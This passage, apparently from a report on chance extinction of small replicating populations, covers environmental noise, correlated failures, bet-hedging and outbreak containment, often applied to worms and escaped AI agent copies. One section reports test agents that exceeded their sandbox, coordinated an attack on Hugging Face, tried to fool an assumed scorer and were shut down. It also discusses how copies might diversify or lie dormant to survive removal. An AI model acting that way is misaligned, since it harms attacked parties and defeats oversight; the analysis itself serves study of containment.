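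Correlation between one year's conditions and the next can matter more. Lande assumed that each year's conditions were independent of the last, but droughts and economic slumps tend to persist. Kamenev, Meerson and Shklovskii (2008), in *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment*, compared how long conditions persist with the time the population needs to recover, about 1/*r*, or ten years at a growth rate of 0.1. They found the familiar power law when conditions vary strongly and change much faster than the population recovers. Extinction then most likely happens through a short catastrophe in which the growth rate drops from *r* to −*r* and stays there long enough to shrink the population to a few individuals.

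When strong variation in conditions persists much longer than the population's recovery time, the mean time to extinction no longer depends on capacity, apart from minor factors, so a larger habitat offers little protection. Extinction then most likely follows a long, mild deterioration that never makes growth negative but leaves the population smaller and slower-growing, and so more likely to die out through ordinary bad luck.

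These results assume that conditions can, very rarely, become arbitrarily bad. *Phase diagram for logistic systems under bounded stochasticity* (Yahalom and Shnerb, 2018) studies a population whose growth rate switches between only two values, *r* + σ and *r* − σ. If *r* is greater than σ, the population grows even in its worst conditions, and the exponential law returns. If *r* is positive but smaller than σ, the power law holds, with an exponent that increases without limit as *r* approaches σ. When *r* is close to zero, populations decline slowly and irregularly, so an observer could see the decline and look for its cause. When *r* is larger, they fluctuate in a narrow band most of the time and then collapse in a rare run of bad years, which past counts do little to predict.

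A population's security therefore depends as much on the worst conditions it will meet as on the average. A worm whose *R* varies between 1.1 and 3 is much more secure than one whose *R* varies between 0.6 and 3, although both satisfy Smith and Wilkinson's criterion.

There is no general answer to whether persistent conditions are worse than rapidly changing ones. Bad years that come together are more dangerous than bad years spread out, which suggests that persistence raises the risk. But simulations have given conflicting results, which Ovaskainen and Meerson attribute partly to differences in the period over which modellers measured extinction and in how the environment acted on births and deaths. *Coloured noise time series as appropriate models for environmental variation* (2020) cites a 1999 study by Morales in which persistence raised the risk when conditions affected the growth rate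 and lowered it when they affected the carrying capacity. *Impact of Colored Environmental Noise on the Extinction of a Long-Lived Stochastic* (2012) models a population with a strong Allee effect. Even fairly weak environmental variation shortens lifetimes exponentially in that model, but the paper does not claim to settle the dispute.

### Tests on living populations

Experiments on extinction times need many populations small enough to die out during the study. Drake (2005), in *Density-Dependent Demographic Variation Determines Extinction Rate of Experimental Populations*, used data from an earlier experiment on 281 laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, whose food supplies varied to different degrees. He fitted models to half of the populations and used them to predict extinctions in the other half. The predictions were accurate or only slightly biased when the model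 let demographic variance change with crowding. They were severely biased when it did not, and forecasts for endangered species usually leave this feature out. Testing the predictions on populations not used for fitting makes this a stronger test than the beetle study in one respect.

*Extinction hazards in experimental Daphnia magna populations* (2012) reports a later experiment with the same species. In one of its two rounds, variable environments made population sizes fluctuate more, as expected, but appeared to reduce the risk of extinction, contradicting the earlier food experiment by Drake and Lodge. Fluctuation in population size is often used as a stand-in for extinction risk, but here the two moved in opposite directions.

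*An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* exposed the fruit fly *Drosophila pallidifrons* to rising temperatures, with and without random temperature variation and with and without a competing species. Flies that faced a steady rise and no competitor lasted about 1.7 generations longer than the others, with a standard error of 0.4. The other three treatments did not differ detectably, so adding variation to competition did no measurable further harm. This small effect fits Lande's result for populations with negative long-run growth. Once the heat became too much for the flies, chance could shift their extinction by a generation or two but could not prevent it.

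## When identical copies succeed or fail together

The conditions in the last section changed from generation to generation, so a line that began badly could survive until they improved. Other conditions are fixed before the first copy arrives. A computer worm may depend on one security hole, which the owners of a network have either patched or left open. Ten AI agents may all rent computers from one supplier, which either checks its customers or doesn't. Identical copies may also share a flaw that stops all of them at the same obstacle. Someone who doesn't know which condition holds may treat it as ordinary chance and put an average extinction probability into the formula *q*ⁿ, which can greatly underestimate the chance that every copy dies out.

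### Averaging in the wrong order

Suppose that conditions are equally likely to be hostile or friendly. In hostile conditions every line dies out, so *q*, the chance that a single founder's line dies out, is 1. In friendly conditions *q* is 0.5, as for a replicator with an R0 of 2 and constant rates. A single founder therefore has a 75 per cent chance of failing. If ten founders failed independently, the chance that they all fail would be 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent.

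But the ten founders do not each draw their own conditions. Half the time conditions are hostile and all ten fail. The other half of the time, all ten fail with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The true figure is just over 50 per cent:

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.5005.$$

The correct calculation is Smith and Wilkinson's average of *Q*ⁿ, where *Q* is now one line's extinction probability under a single lasting condition. Once the condition is fixed, the founders' fates are independent, so the power comes first and the averaging afterwards:

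$$P(\text{all } n \text{ fail}) = E[Q^n] \;\ge\; \left(E[Q]\right)^n.$$

The inequality holds because the curve *x*ⁿ bends upwards and so never lies below its tangent. If *m* is the mean of *Q*, the tangent at *m* gives

$$Q^n \ge m^n + n\,m^{n-1}(Q-m)$$

under every condition. Averaging removes the last term, because *Q* − *m* averages to zero. The two sides are equal only if there is one founder or if *Q* is the same in all conditions. With two founders the gap is exactly the variance of *Q*, and in the example they both fail 62.5 per cent of the time instead of 56.25.

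As *n* grows, the risk of extinction falls toward the probability that conditions are hopeless, but never below it. When R0 was 2 and founders were independent, seven founders brought the risk below 1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that conditions are hopeless, seven founders face a risk of 5.7 per cent and a million founders face 5 per cent. If conditions are at worst bad rather than hopeless, the risk keeps falling toward zero as founders are added. If *Q* were 0.95 instead of 1 in the hostile case, ten founders would all fail 30 per cent of the time, but a hundred would all fail only 0.3 per cent of the time.

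The correlation between the fates of two copies isn't enough to work out the risk that ten will all fail. In the example, this correlation is one third for any two founders, and ten founders all fail 50 per cent of the time. If *Q* instead varies smoothly between 0 and 1 (following a beta distribution) with the same mean and correlation, they all fail 34 per cent of the time.

The risk also depends on how many separate sets of conditions the founders face. In the table, ten founders arrive in groups. Each group has its own set of conditions, which all its members share, with the same even odds as before.

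| Groups | Founders in each | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 26.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.6% |

In every row, an average of 2.5 of the ten lines survive. With a single group, though, usually either none survive or about five do.

### What a run of failures teaches

Suppose that three founders arrive one after another in the same place and all three lines die out. In hostile conditions that was certain, and in friendly conditions it had a probability of 0.5³, or one in eight. The two kinds of conditions were equally likely beforehand, so the chance that conditions are hostile is now

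$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac18} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 89\%.$$

After three failures, a fourth founder in the same place has about a 94 per cent chance of failing. If each founder's conditions were independent, the earlier failures would not matter and the chance would still be 75 per cent. If even one line had established itself in the same place, conditions there would have to be friendly, and the next founder's chance of failing would drop to 50 per cent.

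The 89 per cent figure depends on the starting odds of hostile conditions. If only one place in ten is hostile, three failures raise the chance of hostile conditions to 47 per cent. The inference also applies only to places that share the condition, so even thirty failures on a patched network would be little evidence about an unpatched one.

### Mixed and uniform founders

If founders with different genes have different weaknesses, a mixed group should die out less often than a uniform one, for the same reason that ten groups do better than one in the table. Forsman (2013), in *Effects of genotypic and phenotypic variation on establishment*, combined 18 experiments on plants and animals and found that more varied founder groups were more likely to establish. The effect was stronger in the wild than in the laboratory, which makes sense if conditions in the wild can become harmful in more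 ways. According to the review *Biological invasions, climate change and genomics*, Forsman's analysis controlled for population size, so the varied groups did not succeed merely by being larger.

*Polyandry provides reproductive and genetic benefits in colonising populations* followed flour beetle colonies at a high temperature, 53 founded by females that had mated with one male and 55 by females that had mated with several. Six of the one-mate colonies (11 per cent) died out in the first generation, and none of the multiple-mate colonies did. If the number of mates made no difference, all six losses would have fallen in the one-mate group only about 1 per cent of the time. Across all generations, the median population was 85 beetles in the one-mate colonies and 162 in the others.

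A shared condition seems to have caused the early losses. If a female has only one mate and he is infertile, all her eggs fail together. Inbreeding would probably take longer to do damage, because brothers and sisters have to mate first, but it could explain some of the later difference in size.

Splitting founders into several arrivals might also spread the risk, but experiments have given conflicting results. *Parsing propagule pressure* used flour beetles from a well-mixed stock and concluded that the number of introductions, not their size, drives success in a new environment. This may be because conditions differed between arrivals, or because later beetles topped up dwindling colonies. In *Prior adaptation diversity and introduction frequency*, the pattern of arrivals did not significantly affect establishment. Having founders already adapted to the environment mattered about as much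 as the number of founders, even when only part of the group was adapted.

A mixed group may therefore do well just because it is more likely to include a good type. Suppose one clone has a *q* of 0.5 and another cannot survive. Ten founders of the good clone all fail 0.1 per cent of the time, ten of the bad clone always fail, and five of each all fail 3 per cent of the time. The mixed group's failure rate is far below the 50 per cent average of the two uniform groups, but above that of the good clone alone. *Benefits of increased colonist quantity and genetic diversity for colonization* reports results consistent with this from an experiment with nine clones of the water flea *Daphnia pulex*. Larger-bodied clones gained less from arriving in greater numbers, and diversity tended to help fast-growing clones less.

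The case for diversity is weaker than Forsman's result suggests. *Intraspecific diversity poorly predicts invasibility and invasiveness*, a later meta-analysis of 107 results from 35 studies, found that diversity within a species is a poor predictor of how well it invades or resists invasion. The meta-analysis is larger than Forsman's test but doesn't repeat it directly, because it pools experiments that varied diversity in the invading species with others that varied it in the resident species. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* also points out that single genotypes and clonal plants caused many plant invasions.

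Ten identical founders in the example succeed half the time, so successful clones are consistent with the calculation. A list of successful invaders also leaves out the uniform introductions that failed. But the clones show that uniform founders can establish a lasting population, and *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* notes that it is less clear how much of the benefit of larger introductions comes from genetics and how much from numbers alone.

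### Errors that AI models share

Copies of one AI model run on the same weights, so they are more alike than the beetles in most groups. Most of the evidence about shared failures, however, comes from comparing different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

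Kim and colleagues also, in effect, tested *q*ⁿ. They simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank the same job applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. An average applicant therefore had a 75 per cent chance of rejection at any one firm, the same as a founder's chance of failure in the example. If the firms' decisions were independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the share was about 20 per cent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, and good judges would all have rejected them. That affects whether the rejections were fair, but the 20 attempts were still not independent, because they shared the same weak application.

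Newer models seem no less alike in forecasting and law. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts helps only about as much as having 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of the correlation must come from events that surprised everyone, but such events also raise the correlation among human forecasters.

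In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. But a population of copies persists if even one line succeeds, so the more relevant figure is that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. By that measure, mixing different models cut the failure rate from 9.5 per cent for the best model alone to 1.6 per cent, even though their errors were strongly correlated.

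Copies of a single model would have less of that protection. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that the code one model wrote varied less than the code it had learned from, and that changing the model's prompts and sampling settings did not fix this. None of these studies measured whether an agent could keep itself running. They also mostly report agreement between pairs of models, which does not determine how often ten copies would fail together.

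### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor worked at OpenAI for six days and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

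OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. One agent set up an unsanctioned message board, about 1,200 agents found and used it, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

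Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. Participation had been about 20 per cent until one agent confirmed a way in, and then it climbed within hours. Hundreds of independent decisions would not all shift at the same moment, even if they could produce a high rate. The agents shifted together because the board gave them a common cause to respond to.

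The agents also behaved alike without being in contact. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, also about five hours apart. New arrivals often seemed to understand very terse messages at once, which METR suggests may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The incident can't show how much of the 90 per cent came from the shared model and how much from the shared news.

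Agents on the message board shared an assumption that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such check. Within hours of the board's start, the agents had found a way to produce answers that would have passed, yet they spent days trying to fool the check they had assumed. The assumption came from a paper describing the test, so copies reading the same paper could have made the same mistake without a message board.

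These observations did not test survival, because OpenAI supplied the machines and budgets and the agents did not have to make copies or find computers to keep going. METR counted how many agents joined an activity, which does not give an estimate of *q* or R0. Its records also leave out the tens of thousands of agents that had not found the board. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warns that it may not have caught all their errors.

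The way the activity ended does resemble a shared removal. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, although they came from batches with different start times. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped. METR does not know the cause but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Having hundreds of copies does not protect against a shutdown by a single operator. Copies spread over machines with different owners would not share that weakness, although they might share others, such as dependence on a common supplier.

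### Why copies may still differ

Copies with the same weights can behave differently because what they do also depends on their instructions, what they have read so far and the machines they are using. The agents in OpenAI's test had different tasks and budgets. One judged the attack on Hugging Face to be malicious and stayed out of it. Another took part but refrained from deleting or restarting the company's machines. METR found that such concerns only rarely limited what the agents did.

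Rare differences between copies are much more likely to save a large population than a small one. Suppose that in hostile conditions each copy has a 1 per cent chance, independently of the others, of doing something that gives it the same odds as in friendly conditions. Then *Q* in hostile conditions is 0.995 instead of 1. Ten copies still all fail about 48 per cent of the time, hardly better than before, while a thousand copies all fail only 0.3 per cent of the time. A handful of escaped copies would therefore gain little from occasional differences in behaviour. They would need differences large enough to put several of them in separate conditions, such as running on unrelated machines or following very different plans.

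Communication can help copies too, because the others can learn from one copy's failure. In OpenAI's test, one agent volunteered for an experiment that risked crashing its machine, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes other agents were posting warnings not to repeat it, and METR reports that the agents became much more careful. Copies that could not communicate might have tried the same experiment and failed one after another.

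Bad information spreads just as easily. Another agent predicted a wave of machine restarts and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the restarts did not come when it expected them. A warning is useful only if it is true and the copies have something safer to do. If not, communication makes copies succeed or fail together when they would otherwise have done so independently. We can't tell from this incident whether the benefit or the harm would be greater among copies that had to find their own computers, because OpenAI was running all of these agents.

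## Bet-hedging as a defence against chance extinction

Copies that share every weakness would do better as a group if they differed. Some organisms seem to have evolved ways of making their offspring differ, or of avoiding risk altogether, that lower their average number of offspring but make that number vary less. Biologists call this bet-hedging.

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, describe a mother who lays two eggs where each nest has an even chance of flooding. If she uses one nest, both young survive or neither does. If she uses two, the chance of losing both falls from a half to a quarter. She averages one survivor either way, but the variance falls from 1 to 0.5. Under the strict definition, using two nests would count as bet-hedging only if building the second one also lowered her average number of surviving young.

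### Playing safe, spreading out and flipping a coin

*Bet-hedging as an evolutionary game* (Olofsson, Ripa and Jonzén, 2009) lists three forms of bet-hedging. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual follows a low-risk strategy that does tolerably well in all conditions. In diversified bet-hedging, a parent produces several kinds of offspring. In adaptive coin flipping, each individual takes one of several forms at random, with fixed probabilities. This is also a simple way for identical copies to become diverse.

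Starrfelt and Kokko compare the forms of bet-hedging using a 1987 example from Seger and Brockmann. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and every plant in the population has the same weather. The table gives each type's reproductive success on a common scale.

| Type of plant | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
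| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist (conservative) | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixture (44% dry type, 56% wet type) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean but outgrows both specialists because long-run growth depends on the geometric mean. Over a century with equal numbers of wet and dry years, its lineage would end nearly four times as large as the wet-year specialist's, and the mixture's would end larger still.

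A type's average success in a given year varies from year to year, and this variance is ρσ². Here σ² is the variance in one individual's success and ρ is the correlation between two individuals of the same type. If μ is the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean is approximately

$$G \approx \mu - \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

The generalist reduces σ² to zero. Individuals of the mixed type run about as much risk as specialists, but the correlation between them falls from 1 to about 0.01, because some of them suit the weather in any given year. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the conservative and diversified forms as two ends of a continuum, since a strategy can lower both σ² and the correlation.

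### Seeds that wait

The classic model of bet-hedging comes from Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). An annual plant's seeds can germinate or stay dormant in the soil, and Cohen derived the fraction that should germinate for any combination of yields and seed survival.

Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates yields four new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed always survives. If a fraction *g* germinates each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by 1 + 3*g* in a good year and 1 − *g* in a bad one. The arithmetic mean is 1 + *g*, which is highest when every seed germinates. The long-run growth factor is

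$$\sqrt{(1+3g)(1-g)} = \sqrt{1+2g-3g^2},$$

which is highest at *g* = 1/3.

| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One sixth | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| One half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If all the seeds germinate, the first bad year kills the whole population, even though the expected number of seeds doubles every year.

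Like the worm, a germinating seed leaves either four offspring or none, with the same probabilities. The worms' outcomes were independent, so some lines survived, but the seeds all share the same weather. If every seed germinates each year, extinction is certain, because a bad year will eventually kill them all.

If each seed had its own weather, dormancy would not change the extinction probability at all. A seed would then stay as it is with probability 1 − *g* and otherwise leave none or four, so *q* would satisfy

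$$q = (1-g)\,q + g\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q^4\right).$$

The dormant terms cancel, leaving the worm's equation, whose solution is 0.544. Dormancy protects against bad years that affect all the seeds at once, but it only delays the outcome when seeds fail independently. It does little for a lone founder, which must eventually germinate and fails half the time when it does.

Bet-hedging also requires a low death rate among dormant seeds. Rees (1994) notes that a plant whose seeds never germinated would die out too, as the seeds perished in the soil. If a fifth of the dormant seeds in the example died each year, the best fraction to germinate would be three eighths, but the long-run growth factor would be exactly 1, so extinction would be certain even at that fraction.

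### Independent luck in small groups

The geneticist J. H. Gillespie showed in 1974 that variance can matter even when individuals' fates are independent. His result concerns types that compete in a population of fixed size *N*. Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, gives it as

$$W_{\text{effective}} = w - \frac{\text{variance}}{N},$$

where *w* is the mean number of offspring and the variance is that within a generation. The penalty for variance shrinks as 1/*N*, because independent luck averages out. For the mother with two eggs, a second nest lowers the variance by 0.5 and so is worth 0.05 offspring in a population of 10 but only 0.0005 in a population of 1,000. If it cost her 1 per cent of her young, it would pay only in populations of fewer than about 50.

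Lehmann and Balloux (2007), in *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations*, suggest that biologists largely ignored Gillespie's result because they took natural populations to be large. Introductions, however, are small by definition. Among the flour beetle colonies in the last section, each founded by a single female, those whose founder had mated with several males had fewer early extinctions. In a large population, multiple mating would bring almost no benefit of this kind, because good and bad luck would average out across many females.

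The extinction probabilities worked out earlier show the same effect in a growing population. A replicator with an R0 of 1.5 and Poisson offspring has a *q* of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for one with an R0 of 2 and constant rates, so a lone founder is more likely to establish itself with the lower average. With ten founders, both types fail less than once in a thousand introductions. The steadier type still has a small advantage, but its expected population is about 18 times smaller after ten generations. Its lower variance helps almost entirely in the first few generations, while its lower R0 slows growth in every generation.

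More variance is sometimes better. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) explains that riskier behaviour raises average success when each extra unit of payoff is worth more than the last. Below an Allee threshold, each extra founder adds more to the chance of establishment than the last. In the earlier example with a threshold at ten, five founders establish a population 6 per cent of the time. An even chance of having ten founders or none would raise that to 25 per cent.

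### Bacteria, viruses and desert plants

In many bacteria, a few cells in a genetically uniform population temporarily stop growing. Many antibiotics kill mainly growing cells, so the dormant cells survive and later produce descendants as vulnerable as the original population. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, cite work by Kussell and colleagues in which this behaviour appears to be an adaptation tuned to how conditions change.

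The virus lambda, which infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*, can either multiply immediately and burst its host or insert its genes into the host's chromosome and remain latent. Latency produces fewer viruses now but protects the lineage if new hosts are scarce. The choice is only partly random, because it also depends on the state of the host and on how many viruses have infected it.

Desert annuals provide the most direct test of Cohen's model. Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarises 21 years of records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. Species whose reproduction varied more from year to year germinated a smaller fraction of their seeds, as the model predicts. Other differences between species could also produce this correlation. In 2014, Gremer and Venable went beyond the correlation and accurately predicted low germination in species whose seeds survived well in the soil and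 whose seedlings had variable success.

Some seeds may stay dormant in response to information about growing conditions. In *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, Gremer, Kimball and Venable examined 12 species and distinguished bet-hedging from predictive germination, in which seeds time their emergence to favourable conditions. A plant may do both, so dormancy alone is not evidence of bet-hedging.

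### Evolving a random switch

In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (2009), Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues watched random switching evolve in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They put 12 lines through 16 rounds that alternated between still and shaken flasks. A round ended when some cells formed colonies that looked different from those of their immediate ancestor. The researchers then started the next round with cells from one of these colonies and discarded the common type.

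Most lines met the rule through new mutations, but in two of the 12, a type evolved whose cells switched at random between having and lacking a capsule, a slimy outer coat. This type formed two kinds of colony without further mutation, so a different form was always available when the rule excluded the common one. Both switching types lasted for the remaining seven rounds. When Beaumont and colleagues reran the regime on one of them but ignored the variants that came from switching, it died out every time.

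That type differed from the original ancestor by nine mutations. Putting the last mutation into its immediate ancestor caused switching, and reversing it stopped the switching. The same mutation also caused switching in the original ancestor, but it gave no detectable growth advantage there without the earlier mutations. When Beaumont and colleagues repeated one round many times, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 from the original one.

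The experiment shows that selection can produce random switching and that the switching kept the line alive. It is weaker evidence that hedging gives a net advantage when it slows growth, because each round started from a single new colony, which removed competition from faster-growing types. Beaumont and colleagues state that these types would otherwise have eliminated the switcher.

### What counts as proof

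The review *Adaptive noise* warns that biologists often call random switching bet-hedging, apparently just because it produces diversity. Tal and Tran point out that diversity can also come from genetic differences or from a division of labour in a stable environment.

Simons set out six increasingly convincing kinds of evidence, which *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* summarises:

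1. a trait that might be a hedge
2. measured variation in the relevant conditions
3. a genetic basis for the variability
4. effects of the different forms on survival or reproduction
5. an experiment in which hedging raises the geometric mean in a changing environment
6. a match between the observed amount of hedging and the predicted optimum

The fly study, on differences in attraction to light, claims only the first three. For microbes, *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* adds that the cells must be genetically identical and switch reversibly, and that conditions must change too unpredictably for sensing them to be worthwhile.

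The desert annuals come closest to meeting the sixth standard, though the evidence comes mainly from comparisons between species. In 2020, Tal and Tran still described proven cases in the wild as elusive. The mathematics of hedging is therefore much better established than any estimate of how common it is.

### When somebody plans the hedge

Selection can produce a hedge only if lines with and without it have lived through enough environmental changes for the difference to matter. Selection can also hardly favour hedging within a generation once the population is large. A designer faces neither limit. *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle* cites peasant farmers scattering their fields and foragers sharing food as ways to avoid catastrophic shortfalls. Somebody who releases a computer worm from many machines at once also reduces the role of chance. A program's lack of an evolutionary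 history is therefore no evidence that it does not hedge.

A planner may also want a safer strategy than the one selection favours. Tal and Tran connect bet-hedging to John Kelly's 1956 work on gambling, in which the stake that maximises expected wealth eventually ruins the gambler and a smaller one maximises long-run growth. In their model of competing lines, the growth-maximising strategy remains the stable outcome even when lines face a low risk of extinction. Gamblers and investors often stake less than Kelly's formula recommends because they find the swings too risky.

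Cohen's seeds have the same long-run growth factor, 1.12 a year, whether a sixth or a half of them germinate, but germinating a sixth is much safer. In a population large enough for only the weather to matter, the chance of ever falling to a tenth of the starting size is about 40 per cent if half the seeds germinate and about 0.1 per cent if a sixth do. If a third germinate, which maximises growth, the chance is between 7 and 10 per cent.

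Tal and Tran note that gamblers who estimate probabilities from past data often bet too much. A planner who believed that three years in four were good, when only half were, would germinate two thirds of the seeds. The long-run growth factor would then be exactly 1, and the population would eventually die out. Copies that planned from the same mistaken forecast would all make this error.

Good information about coming conditions increases growth more than hedging does. Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* analyses organisms that receive some of this information. In the example, a perfect forecast would let every seed germinate in good years and none in bad ones, raising growth from 1.15 to 2 a year. An agent that could observe and respond to its conditions might therefore do better than one following any fixed random rule, but only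 if the signs were reliable and appeared in time.

Bet-hedging makes it harder to tell whether a population that disappears early is extinct. In Cohen's model, a lone surviving seed has a 13 per cent chance of producing no plant for five years if a third of seeds germinate each year, and a 40 per cent chance if a sixth do. A count of only active AI copies would record a dormant population as extinct. Dormancy helps only if bad conditions are temporary. At a site where no seed could ever reproduce, it would delay extinction but not prevent it.

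## Stopping an outbreak early by isolation and contact tracing

When a new disease appears, health authorities try to make its lines of infection more likely to die out by isolating people who fall ill and tracing their contacts, which means finding the people each case may have infected. These measures lower the effective reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections per case with countermeasures in place. (R0 is the average without them.) If R falls below 1, the outbreak is certain to end. If R stays above 1, chance may still end the outbreak, provided the measures begin while there are only a few cases. Taking down copies of a worm or an AI agent would work in the same two ways.

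### The same cut against one copy or twenty

If copies are made and removed at constant rates, each copy's line dies out with probability 1/R, so the lines of *N* copies all die out with probability (1/R)ᴺ. The table gives this containment probability for R = 2 and two reduced values of R.

| Copies when measures begin | R stays at 2 | R falls to 1.2 | R falls to 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
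| 5 | 3% | 40% | 78% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 2.6% | 38% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.8% |

Cutting R from 2 to 1.2 helps most when there are three copies, raising the probability of containment by 45 percentage points. With twenty copies it adds less than three points, and with a hundred almost none. Reliably containing a hundred copies requires cutting R below 1.

These figures do not depend on how the measures lower R. Authorities could reduce the copying rate by 40 per cent, raise the removal rate by two-thirds, or stop 40 per cent of new copies before they reproduce. Each gives an R of 1.2 and the same chance of containing the copies already at large.

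### The race between detection and growth

Isolation can begin only after someone notices the outbreak, and cases usually increase in the meantime. Suppose that each case causes 0.3 infections a day and recovers at a rate of 0.15 a day. R0 is then 2, and the expected number of cases doubles every 4.6 days. When isolation and contact tracing begin, the rate at which cases stop infecting others rises to 0.25 a day, and R falls to 1.2. The table shows results for outbreaks that start from one case.

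| Day measures begin | Outbreaks still going | Average cases in those outbreaks | Chance that measures contain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 56% | 8 | 39% |
| 20 | 51% | 39 | 11% |
| 30 | 50% | 179 | 3% |

By day 10, 44 per cent of the outbreaks have ended without intervention. Isolation and contact tracing contain 39 per cent of the remaining outbreaks, which average eight cases. This is higher than the 23 per cent chance of containing an outbreak of exactly eight cases, because some of the remaining outbreaks have only one or two cases and are much easier to stop.

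Delay also matters when measures push R below 1. The outbreak then ends however late the measures begin, but with an R of 0.8, each case present when they begin eventually leads to four more on average. Starting on day 10 would lead to about 32 further cases, and starting on day 30 to about 700.

*Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strength of an outbreak, which R0 measures, from its speed, which depends on the generation time (the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes). If R0 is 2, cases increase about 28-fold in ten days under the simplest growth formula when the average generation time is three days, but only about threefold when it is nine days. A short generation time also means that traced contacts may already have infected others when the tracers reach them.

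### Transmission before symptoms

Isolating a patient prevents only the infections that the patient would have caused afterwards. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, therefore described each disease by R0 and by θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who have not yet developed symptoms or never do. If isolation begins as soon as people fall ill and is a fraction ε effective, then

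$$R = R_0\,(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\theta).$$

With perfect isolation this becomes R0θ, the average number of people a case infects while showing no symptoms. Isolation alone can then control the outbreak if θ is below 1/R0. For a disease with an R0 of 3, this requires less than a third of transmission to happen without symptoms.

SARS met this condition comfortably. Virus levels in patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, and detailed studies had found no confirmed transmission by people without symptoms. Fraser and colleagues chose assumptions that made θ as large as possible and still estimated it at under 11 per cent. For pandemic influenza, which people pass on much sooner after infection, they estimated 30 to 50 per cent. The table applies their formula to both diseases with an R0 of 3, which is within their estimate of 2 to 4 for SARS in Hong Kong.

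| Effectiveness of isolation | R for SARS (θ = 11%) | R for influenza (θ = 30%) | R for influenza (θ = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 1.11 | 1.65 |
| 75% | 0.998 | 1.43 | 1.88 |

SARS would barely decline if isolation were 75 per cent effective. Influenza with a θ of 50 per cent would keep growing even if authorities isolated every patient at the first symptom. Both diseases are assigned the same R0 only for comparison, since Fraser and colleagues could not put a lower limit on R0 for a new influenza strain.

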